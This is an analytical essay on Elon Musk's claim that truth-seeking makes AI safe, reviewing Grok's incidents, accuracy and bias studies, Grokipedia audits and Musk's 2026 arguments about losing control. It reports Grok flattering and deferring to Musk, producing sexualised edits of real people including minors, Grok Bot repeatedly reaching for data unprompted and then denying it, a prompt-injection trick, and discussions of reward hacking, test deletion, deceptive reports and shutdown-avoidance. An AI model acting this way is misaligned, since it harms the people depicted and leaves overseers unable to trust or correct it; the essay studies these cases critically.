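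It is very unlikely that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, so the instructions seem to have had effects their writers didn't foresee. Critics mostly blamed the "politically incorrect" line. xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the posts but gave Grok 4 a similar line at its launch a day later, according to The Decoder. Grok 4 produced no similar outburst in its first weeks, which suggests that the line wasn't enough on its own to cause the failure, though Grok 4 was also a different model. A prompt can only bring out behavior that training has made possible, so giving the same instructions to rival models would help show how much of the fault lay in Grok's training.

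At Grok 4's launch, Musk didn't address the malfunction directly. He compared AI to a "super-genius child" that would eventually outsmart its parents, and said it needed the right values before xAI put it into robots (The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*). That was a change from 2023, when he rejected programmed morality.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Grok 4 soon failed in a similar way, but for a different reason. When asked for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", which was by then a popular joke.

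A more revealing failure was that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. When Willison asked about the conflict in the Middle East without mentioning Musk, Grok looked up Musk's position and explained that it "could provide context, given his influence", as quoted in The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it*. When somebody asked for the best type of mango, Grok answered without looking up his opinion.

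The published prompt did not instruct Grok to do this. According to xAI, in an explanation Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said to align itself with them. Willison had guessed much the same. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*).

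This incident matters more for Musk's proposal than an employee's edit does. xAI had asked the model to seek the truth and be non-partisan, but it still consulted Musk's opinions on contested subjects. xAI could explain the model's reasoning afterwards, but not why training had produced that reasoning.

In November 2025 Grok flattered Musk, telling users that he was fitter overall than the basketball star LeBron James and ranked among the ten greatest minds in history. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me", and many of the replies disappeared. Trick questions may explain some of the replies, but others were answers to straightforward requests for a comparison. Grok 4.1, which xAI released that month, did worse than Grok 4 on the company's sycophancy tests, but those tests don't measure flattery of an owner, so they can't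 show why Grok flattered Musk. The episode suggests that telling Grok in July to ignore Musk's beliefs had not removed its bias in his favour.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, Grok began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted on X. A typical request, according to The Independent, was "put her in a transparent bikini". Some of the pictures showed children. Masnick and Bode recount on the blog Techdirt that Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and replied "perfect" to the result. Grok generated an apology for a sexualised image of minors and an admission that safeguards had failed, but only after a user prompted it to respond (*xAI’s Grok Faces Backlash Over Nonconsensual Sexualized Image Edits*).

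Musk put the responsibility on users and said that anyone who made illegal material with Grok would face consequences. In January he said he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, "literally zero". His denial did not address the accusation that Grok had also made images of children in sexualised clothing. xAI had given its image generator a "spicy mode" for adult content, while other mainstream chatbots blocked pornographic images, so this failure did not come from a stray line in a prompt.

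The company first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. According to StartupCafe's *Platforma X (Twitter) investighează postări rasiste şi ofensatoare generate de inteligența artificială*, later in January it restricted editing further and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing in countries where they were illegal, which it did not name. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. On 26 January Musk posted a joke about the new limits, captioned "It's so hard to get the moderation just right".

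American police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X itself reported them. Victims have sued xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued a user. New Mexico filed its own suit on 1 December 2026 (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*), a week after Virginia and Oregon. It alleges that the companies promoted "spicy" content that rivals prohibited and ignored warnings from employees and testers. The state wants an injunction, the profits and $5,000 for each wilful violation (News, 2026, *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material*).

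When someone asks Grok in a public thread to undress a woman in a photograph, the picture can humiliate her even if nobody believes it is real. A caption saying "edited by AI" would make the post truthful but leave most of the harm. An AI that refused to make fake photographs only because they deceive people would therefore have no reason to refuse a labeled one. To prevent the harm, an AI needs to take consent into account or its makers have to forbid such requests, and both require someone to choose a moral rule.

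### From answers to actions: Grok Bot

In August 2026 xAI introduced Grok Bot, a set of AI agents that work around the clock on their own computer (Knudsen (2026), in *SpaceX AIs nye KI-agenter kommer med egen «datamaskin» og jobber hele tiden*). Agents act for their users, for example by booking a flight or reading email, so their failures are evidence about whether people can control them as well as whether they tell the truth.

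By October, chief executive Shane Mac had found his bank balances and spending in his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. A week later, Musk promised that SpaceX would cover any losses if the bot made a mistake with a purchase or leaked a customer's card details, and said neither had happened so far (*Маск заявил, что SpaceX покроет все убытки пользователей при использовании Grok Bot* (2026)). This is a serious commitment for purchases, but compensation can't undo a leak of private information.

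In November, the security company NewCore reported that two Grok Bots on its employees' accounts had made 31 unprompted requests over five days to read calendars, email and other services. One bot's owner turned down its offers of regular check-ins four times in an afternoon, and the bot replied, "I won't set that up", according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. The next morning it tried to access every service it had ever been connected to. When the owner asked, it denied having made any requests.

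The denial may have been an honest mistake. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) says that none of the requests appeared in the bot's chat history. If Grok had no other record of them when it answered, it had no information that contradicted its denial. This is hardly better for the owner, because honesty helps with control only if the system has an accurate record of what it has done.

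NewCore says xAI's support staff told it that the requests came from a built-in feature that periodically looks for tasks. At first, nobody outside xAI could switch it off. NewCore contacted the company on 4 November, and eight days later xAI gave administrators a switch but left the feature on by default (UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*). NewCore sells the gateway that blocked all 31 requests, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. xAI didn't answer questions from the news site Ars Technica. By NewCore's account, the gateway kept the bot under human control, but people could not have relied on the bot's promise, its own report or its settings.

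Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, leaked data because of a security mistake by engineers, which even a perfectly truth-seeking model would not have prevented. The agent gave users' apps web addresses made of four random words, which allow up to about 275 billion combinations. But it put the words in the part of the address that computers look up in public directories, so outsiders could find the apps without guessing. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports that the leak exposed thousands of users' information and some of the company's own.

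### How far xAI's defence goes

xAI did correct many of these faults, often within a day or two. Its openness about prompts was also unusual. When The Verge checked in May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were the only major AI companies it found that had published theirs. Grok answers in public on X, too, where anyone can take a screenshot, while most people use rival chatbots in private. Some of Grok's reputation may therefore reflect how visible its failures are.

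Publishing Grok's prompts helped less than it could have because xAI updated the files by hand. The published history did not contain the sentence that xAI blamed for the July episode, and Willison afterward recommended an automatic system. Most of the corrections were changes to prompts or settings, which can suppress a tendency without removing it from the model.

Grok has contradicted Musk in public many times. The February instruction to ignore critical sources would have been pointless if Grok had never called him a spreader of misinformation. In November 2026 it criticised him for associating on X with a man whom *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes as a real Nazi. Musk has clearly not made Grok a reliable mouthpiece, either because he hasn't tried hard enough or because he can't. But neither contradicting its owner nor flattering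 him shows that a model is following the evidence, and the same model can do both on different days.

Rivals have had comparable failures. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people after it drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. As Musk complained, the company's aims had overridden historical accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and in October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI over alleged dangers to children. Other systems also share Grok's vulnerability to hidden instructions. In August 2026 people put false accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination in their X profiles, then got Grok to repeat them by asking it to read the profiles out. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* notes that similar tricks have worked on other advanced systems.

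These comparisons are good evidence that xAI is not the only careless AI company. They give less support to Musk's claim that truth-seeking is the best route to safe AI. If that claim were true, one would expect Grok to do better than models whose makers never adopted truth-seeking as an aim.

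## 2025–2026: measurements of Grok's accuracy and political slant

Incidents can't settle that comparison, because nobody counts the correct answers. MASK doesn't help either, because it measures honesty rather than truthfulness. A fair test of truth-seeking would use questions with known answers, give credit for admitting ignorance, and apply the same standard to claims that favour the left, the right or the model's owner. Researchers have tested Grok on each of these points, but mostly one at a time.

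### Knowledge and guessing

Many knowledge tests score a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally, which gives an advantage to models that always guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to remove that advantage. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. One question is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The model's instructions, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), state that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

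A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that runs the benchmark. It also reports how often a model makes something up when it doesn't have the right answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

In November 2025 Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% (its hallucination rate). That was about 39% of all questions, which left it with a net score near zero. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Grok 4 was one of only three leading models with a net score above zero.

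Grok 4.20 did better still, with a hallucination rate of 22%, a record low at the time, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. But it scored 48 on a general capability index, which its two main rivals led with 57. Artificial Analysis reported that by April 2026 a later build had reached 17%, while the best model from another company was at 25%. This is the strongest independent evidence for xAI's claim to have built an unusually truthful model. But a low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that refused every question would score zero.

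Grok has since lost that lead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version without the questions that had become too easy, listed these leaders at the start of November 2026:

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

No Grok model was in the top three on any of them. Because the questions changed, Grok 4.20's 17% can't be compared directly with Gemini's 4%. Still, Google and Anthropic reached the top without using Musk's theory of safety.

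Grok's weaker position on this test doesn't reflect a general lack of ability. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (August 2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 for general capability, in line with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 did best on tasks that take many steps, such as customer service at a bank. In November, Musk said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, IBTimes UK reported.

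### Asking Grok whether a post is true

People test Grok most publicly when they reply "@grok is this true?" to posts on X. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, this was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X introduced the bot. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests sent to Grok and a rival bot from the search company Perplexity between February and September 2025.

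The first version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64% of the time. A later version used 188 posts and three professionals. There, Grok's rate rose to 57.9% and the professionals' own rate fell to 59.3%, as reported by Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*

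On the larger sample, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker almost as often as another professional did, which is a good result for a bot that usually answers within seconds. But its agreement rate is not an accuracy rate, because the professionals agreed with each other on only 59% of posts and so can't provide a known answer for each one. The rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. Two professionals may differ over whether a post is false or merely misleading, and a bot that calls the same post true has made a worse mistake.

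Renault and his co-authors found no sign that Grok protected Musk's political allies. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, yet Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than other posts. Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people had found the same difference. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

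Wack and Warren collected 47,899 later requests, from January and February 2026. When mixed verdicts and refusals are left out, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true, so it wasn't simply agreeing with every post or with everyone who doubted one. They also had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. It agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts, 80% of its "false" ones, and about 82% overall.

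If the two systems made their mistakes independently, 82% agreement would be consistent with each being right 90% of the time, because both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. But both can search the web, and if they find the same mistaken article, they may both repeat its error. They could then agree just as often while making many more errors. The sample also favours agreement because it leaves out posts that Perplexity could not resolve, and the 82% does not count Grok's mixed verdicts.

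Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Grok was instructed to be skeptical of authority, but users who asked it about a post they doubted would usually have had to take its answer on trust.

Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate, are a human alternative to Grok on X. Wack and Warren found that Grok gave about thirty answers for every questioned post that displayed a note. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou showing that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Grok may be replacing some of the people who could have caught its errors, though other changes at X could also explain part of the decline.

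Breaking news is harder to check. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X filled with fake footage of strikes and recycled pictures from older wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulty checking this material. Manipulated material was far more common in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Wack and Warren's requests end on that day, so we can learn little from their figures about how Grok handled that war. Indicator considers Grok possibly "more right than wrong at scale" but strongly advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story or a picture from a conflict.

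A chatbot that searches can improve when better sources appear. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about AI-generated pictures of the Earth. After it published an article about the pictures, Grok and one Gemini model used the article to answer correctly, while two other Gemini models still got it wrong. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots, including Grok, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time on average. Neither that average nor Full Fact's single example is enough to rank the companies.

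### Political slant

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, March 2026) had eight models act out 20 political situations, such as a friend defending their city's decision to protect undocumented immigrants. Each situation had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models rated the answers for ten traits, including respect for tradition and concern for equality. The ratings gave each model a score from −100 (far right) to +100 (far left).

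Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, and the other seven models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok's score varied so much between situations that its average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Elsewhere the paper reports scores of −17.8 and −22.7 for Grok, so its position to the right of the other models is better established than its exact score.

If zero is the centre, Grok's score of −7.8 makes it the most centrist of the eight models. But Khetan and Khetan also had the judges score an answer written to be balanced, which got +15.5. Measured from that score, Grok is about 23 points to the right, Meta's Llama is about 23 points to the left, and Claude is the closest to the centre, at 9 points to the left. A single balanced answer locates the centre only roughly, but it shows how much the ranking depends on where the judges put the centre.

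The judges also gave Grok the highest score for moral certainty, 17.9 out of 20, and the lowest for weighing competing considerations. No other model scored above 14.7 for certainty, though the role-play required all of them to take firm positions. In one scene about surveillance cameras, Grok attributed its preference for individual sovereignty to "xAI's truth-seeking forge". Facts about crime and privacy can inform that preference, but they can't determine how much weight to give liberty.

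In 2025 The New York Times put the same 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok, so it could measure shifts in the answers without defining a political centre. By July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a favourite concern of his. Neither answer is a verifiable fact, so the change brought Grok closer to Musk's views without making it more accurate.

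None of these scores is an error rate. Suppose that in a debate, 30 of one candidate's 100 claims are false, compared with 10 of the other's 100. A perfect fact-checker would correct the first candidate three times as often and look biased. A careless one that wrongly rejected 20 true claims from each side would look even-handed despite making 40 mistakes. Grok's harsher verdicts on Republican-leaning accounts therefore don't prove a left-wing bias, and its position in *PoliticsBench* doesn't prove that it gets facts wrong. Testing for unfair treatment would require pairs of equally well-supported claims that help opposite sides.

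### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, is xAI's largest truth-seeking product. xAI presented it as a step towards understanding the universe and as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) reports that it opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Grokipedia has not reviewed users' corrections since about April. This is a loss because research on Wikipedia found less bias in articles that people had revised more often.

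The largest audit of its neutrality across countries, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), appeared in July 2026. It compared articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Each politician's ideology came from experts' ratings of their party, not from an AI's judgment. Four language models rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The table gives the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction.

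| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Overall, they rated its articles biased 39% of the time, against 30% for Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more critical of those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia favoured politicians from socially liberal parties, which gives Musk's complaint some support. But the treatment of politicians depended more on party ideology in Grokipedia, where it explained 22% of the variation in ratings, compared with 6% in Wikipedia.

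The judges differed widely in strictness. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so a study with one judge could have found both encyclopedias fairly neutral or both mostly biased. Vlahos and colleagues argue that Grok's criticism of its own encyclopedia shows the bias is in the text and not in the judges. This evidence is thin, since Grok's two averages differ by only 0.04 on a scale where the largest possible bias is 2. Language models are also trained on web text that includes Wikipedia, and may therefore rate writing with a similar tone as neutral. The instructions also defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, though removing the definition left 86% of the ratings in a sample unchanged. No human readers checked the ratings, so nobody yet knows how far people would agree with them.

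In November 2026 Koch and Posztos compared both encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, past and present. For each sentence, a program trained to classify political text estimated the probability that the sentence's writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two probabilities across its sentences.

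In their earlier sample from February, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democratic biographies were on average unchanged. The explanation turned out to be ideology more than party. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia follows roughly this line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The voting score is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. A conservative at +0.5 shifts 0.18 to the right, and a liberal at −0.5 shifts 0.05 to the left. The two encyclopedias match at a score of about −0.3, and Democrats fall on both sides of that point, so their shifts cancel out. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party, perhaps because Grok describes each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. But the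 formula also includes a general shift to the right, since a politician with a score of 0 would move 0.067 in that direction.

They also tested whether the biographies favoured Musk's interests. Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. The biographies of these Republicans shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar contests without his money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The samples are too small to rule out a modest bias, but they rule out a large one. This is a meaningful result in xAI's favour, given the episodes in which Grok flattered Musk or looked up his opinions.

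The two studies' findings match for conservatives but not entirely for liberals. Vlahos and colleagues found harsher treatment of socially liberal politicians, while Koch and Posztos found that the most liberal Americans sounded more liberal. Both can be true, because an article can stress a politician's liberal views and still be unfavourable. The classifier can't reliably distinguish supporting a position from describing it. For example, Wikipedia says that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion, and Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That phrase raised the estimated probability of a conservative author from almost zero to almost one, although both sentences can be accurate.

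Neither study counted false statements, so neither shows which encyclopedia is more accurate. Earlier comparisons summarised by Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia cited weaker sources, especially on political and controversial subjects. That would make errors more likely, but those comparisons used Grokipedia's first version. The articles Vlahos and colleagues examined have since shrunk from an average of about 15,500 words to 6,500.

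### Rewriting the training data

Grokipedia is also the closest public example of Musk's June 2025 plan to have Grok rewrite its own training data. Removing errors is a reasonable aim, but whether the rewrite would help depends on how often Grok would change something that was already right.

When most of a corpus is correct, Grok can add more errors than it removes, even if it rarely makes a true statement false. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains a million statements and 2% of them are false. If Grok finds and fixes 80% of the 20,000 errors, 4,000 remain. If it also introduces errors into 3% of the 980,000 true statements, it adds 29,400 errors, and the revised corpus has 33,400 instead of the original 20,000. To reduce the total, Grok would have to introduce errors into fewer than about 1.6% of the true statements.

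Mistakes in human writing often contradict one another, which can help a model detect them. A single editor would tend to repeat the same mistake everywhere and delete the statements that contradicted it. The audits of Grokipedia suggest that political subjects would be especially vulnerable to such errors. xAI could reduce the risk by keeping the original text beside each correction, much as Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles.

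## 2026: Musk's case once he accepts that humans will lose control

Correcting Grok's prompts or training data works only while people can still do it. During 2026, Musk said more and more plainly that people would eventually lose that ability, and he restated his case for truth-seeking AI on that assumption.

In January Musk told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that AI needs truth, curiosity and beauty, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. A love of beauty might make an AI reluctant to do ugly things to people, but that depends on its taste, since it could find an empty valley more beautiful than a suburb, as many humans do. A love of beauty also doesn't follow from a love of truth, so whoever adds it is choosing a value for the AI. Musk objected to programmed morality in 2023 for that reason.

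In February he posted that "AI must pass the Galileo test". According to The News' *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, he meant that a model should tell the truth however unpopular it is. Galileo was right that the Earth moves, but he also insisted, wrongly, that its motion causes the tides. A fair test would therefore reward a model for following the evidence, not for defiance. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how the model would treat people.

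Musk gave his fullest argument that month, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". In July he told The Economist that his philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride", and in October he joked to the biographer Walter Isaacson, "I hope AI is nice to us" (Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*).

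### What became of merger

Merger has almost disappeared from this argument. When Patel asked how humans should relate to a vast population of AIs, and later what xAI's technical approach was, Musk didn't mention Neuralink. *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*, the Indian Express' account of the July interview, contains nothing about it either, nor does the Chinese business site Huxiu's version of the October interview. Musk hasn't withdrawn the idea, and Neuralink still plans implants for healthy people, but he no longer offers them as the answer when asked about control.

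He also made a good argument against merger in February, though he was talking about companies. According to Patel's transcript, he predicted that companies made up purely of AI and robots would far outperform any with "people in the loop". He said a spreadsheet in which humans calculated some of the cells would be much worse than one the computer calculated alone. A person with an implant would still be like a human calculating some of those cells, however fast the link.

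Musk's favourite picture of a good future is the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks' novels. Its citizens can have neural laces, but superintelligent machines called Minds still run their civilisation.

### The new premises

In 2023 Musk argued that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting. In February he tried to derive their survival from xAI's mission of understanding the universe. As recorded by Cheeky Pint, Collison's podcast, the argument goes like this:

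1. To understand the universe, an AI has to be curious and has to exist.
2. Understanding also takes intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness. The AI would therefore want more of both, and would want them to last longer.
3. Variety counts as well as quantity, so a few more copies of the same robot would be of little interest.
4. Eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny increase in robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humans develop.
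5. So the AI would keep humans and help their civilisation expand.

Musk meant the first premise to be reassuring, but it also gives the AI a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, which is another instance of instrumental convergence. In his blog critique *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Musk would have to explain how his goal overcomes this problem.

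The second premise doesn't require the minds to be human. Musk expects AIs to be more intelligent than people and, on Mowshowitz's reading, conscious, so they could meet the requirement without humans. Mowshowitz adds that an AI curious about humanity's future could most easily settle the question by stopping humanity from developing any further.

Musk seemed to accept part of this. He said it was good for intelligence to spread into the future, "ideally" with humans included, and that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be along for the ride. Mowshowitz credits him with admitting that humans won't be in charge, and doesn't go so far as to call him a successionist, someone content for AI to replace humanity, but thinks the prospect doesn't trouble Musk much.

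Musk's main addition to his 2023 argument is variety, which explains why an AI might prefer one odd species to another billion identical machines. Patel replied that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Whether humans would still matter in that case depends on how the AI measures variety.

Ecologists often measure the variety of a forest using the entropy formula given earlier for information gain, with each species' share of the population in place of a probability. At Musk's ratio of a million to one, humans would raise the variety from zero to about 0.00002 bits if all the silicon minds were copies of one robot. Dividing the robots equally into two designs would raise it by one bit, roughly 50,000 times as much. An AI could instead count the kinds of mind and ignore how common each is. Humans would then be worth keeping, but a few thousand would be enough, and any new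 robot design would count as much as humanity.

Musk has a stronger argument when he says that killing everyone would gain the AI very little material. But Patel suggested that humans were less interesting than "the thing it could turn us into". An AI that remade people would keep their atoms, so the small gain in robots is irrelevant. Musk compared humans only with rocks and identical robots, which, as Mowshowitz points out, leaves out the more interesting alternatives. Mowshowitz also doubts that people would enjoy life if an AI redesigned humanity to be as interesting as possible.

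By October Musk was applying the interest argument to the universe. He told Isaacson that if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it will end boring simulations, so "the most important thing is just don't be boring" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*). Even if he is right about simulations, being interesting is a poor guide to staying safe, because a world war would hold an audience's attention at least as well as a century of peace.

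### Chimpanzees and rocket scientists

Patel pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said Grok would care about expanding human civilisation.

He has since used chimpanzees to make a gloomier point. In July he told The Economist that people were as unlikely to control a superintelligence as chimpanzees were to control people. In October, according to Huxiu, he expected AI to treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by setting boundaries and otherwise leaving them alone. This is a more modest hope than expansion across the galaxy, and his premises support it better, because a reserve preserves a rare kind of mind using few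 resources. However, its inhabitants can't choose its boundaries, and it lasts only as long as its keepers want it to.

Patel also asked why truth-seeking in physics should make an AI good. Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, and nobody would have wanted them to grow ever more powerful. Musk replied that they must have been very truth-seeking for their work to succeed, and that someone stuck in a system doesn't necessarily believe in it. He cited Wernher von Braun, who he said had been put on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons.

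Both men simplified the history. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but he was also an SS officer, and thousands of prisoners died building his V-2 missile. Patel called Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi, although Heisenberg never joined the party.

Musk's answer supports Patel's case more than his own. If von Braun privately disliked the regime, he may have had decent wishes as well as accurate beliefs about rockets, and his rockets still hit London. Mowshowitz remarks that such regimes were largely content for physicists to care about whether the rockets worked, so long as somebody else chose the targets.

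### Putting the values in

Musk reasons that if nobody can control a superintelligence, people can only try to give it the right values beforehand. He cautioned that the results are "only probabilities". He was vague about the method, saying he would tell Grok, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." Mowshowitz calls this "profoundly unserious". The remark was probably half a joke, but it also shows a gap in the argument. If an AI needs that reminder, curiosity isn't enough to make it expand human civilisation, and it is relying on a second value, loyalty to its makers.

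In October, asked what people should do now, Musk also suggested putting fewer dystopian AI scenes on the internet. Huxiu explains the worry that a model trained on stories in which AI destroys humanity might learn to act that way. Experiments on emergent misalignment give this worry some support, since stories could plausibly influence what kind of assistant a model learns to be. But developers can filter or balance their own training data, whatever people post online. A model that behaves well because it was trained on stories about friendly AI has also learned to imitate a character, and Musk would still have to show that it would keep doing so once it became far more capable.

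### Whether reality can check the AI's honesty

Patel's hardest questions were about reward hacking. He said that models can already delete a test their code was supposed to pass, then report success, and that such tricks will become harder to catch as the models improve. Musk replied, "Reality is the best verifier." He said that in future, developers would train AI by testing its inventions against the laws of physics, a test that nobody can cheat.

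Musk is right that physical tests rule out an important class of cheating. A program can fake the result of a software test, but it can't keep a badly designed rocket from exploding by falsifying the records. Training on physical tests should also make an AI's beliefs about physics more accurate, because it needs accurate beliefs to build things that work.

But suppose an AI designs an engine, calculates that it will last 12 flights, and reports that it will last 50. Engineers run the engine for the equivalent of five flights, and it works perfectly. The test confirms the thrust but is too short to expose the false claim about the engine's lifetime, so the AI earns as much reward as it would have for an honest report, or more if customers want a durable engine. Patel made the same point when he said that an AI can fool "our ability to tell what it did with reality".

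Musk's defenders could answer that engineers should test the report too, by running some engines until they break. This would help. If the report makes 50 claims, one of them a lie, and the engineers check five at random, they have a 10% chance of catching it. If a successful lie earns 10 extra points, a penalty above 90 points for getting caught would make lying lower the score on average, and developers can set a penalty that high. The method fails for claims that nobody can test in time, such as a promise that the engine's software contains no hidden shutdown command. A much more intelligent AI would also be good at identifying those claims.

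Musk replied to Patel that humans get fooled by other humans all the time. That is true, but people have roughly equal abilities and can often discover the deception later. Under Musk's forecast, the AI would be vastly more intelligent than the people checking it, and they would already have lost the power to correct any deception they found.

### A debugger for AI

When pressed for xAI's technical approach, Musk named one method, a "debugger" that would let engineers look inside a model, find where its thinking went wrong and trace the error to its origin, down to single neurons if necessary. The error might come from the pretraining data or from a mistake in reinforcement learning. He compared this with stepping through an ordinary program to find the line where somebody typed one equals sign instead of two. He said xAI was working on such tools and praised Anthropic's progress.

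Researchers call this field interpretability and have built parts of what Musk describes. In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is close to Musk's idea of following a thought step by step. But the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of human work.

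Another Anthropic experiment that year tested whether people could trace a model's behaviour to its origin. Researchers secretly trained a model to exploit the known biases of the system that graded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded, using clues from the model's activations, behaviour and training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams knew there was something to find, and the model was much less capable than the ones Musk worries about.

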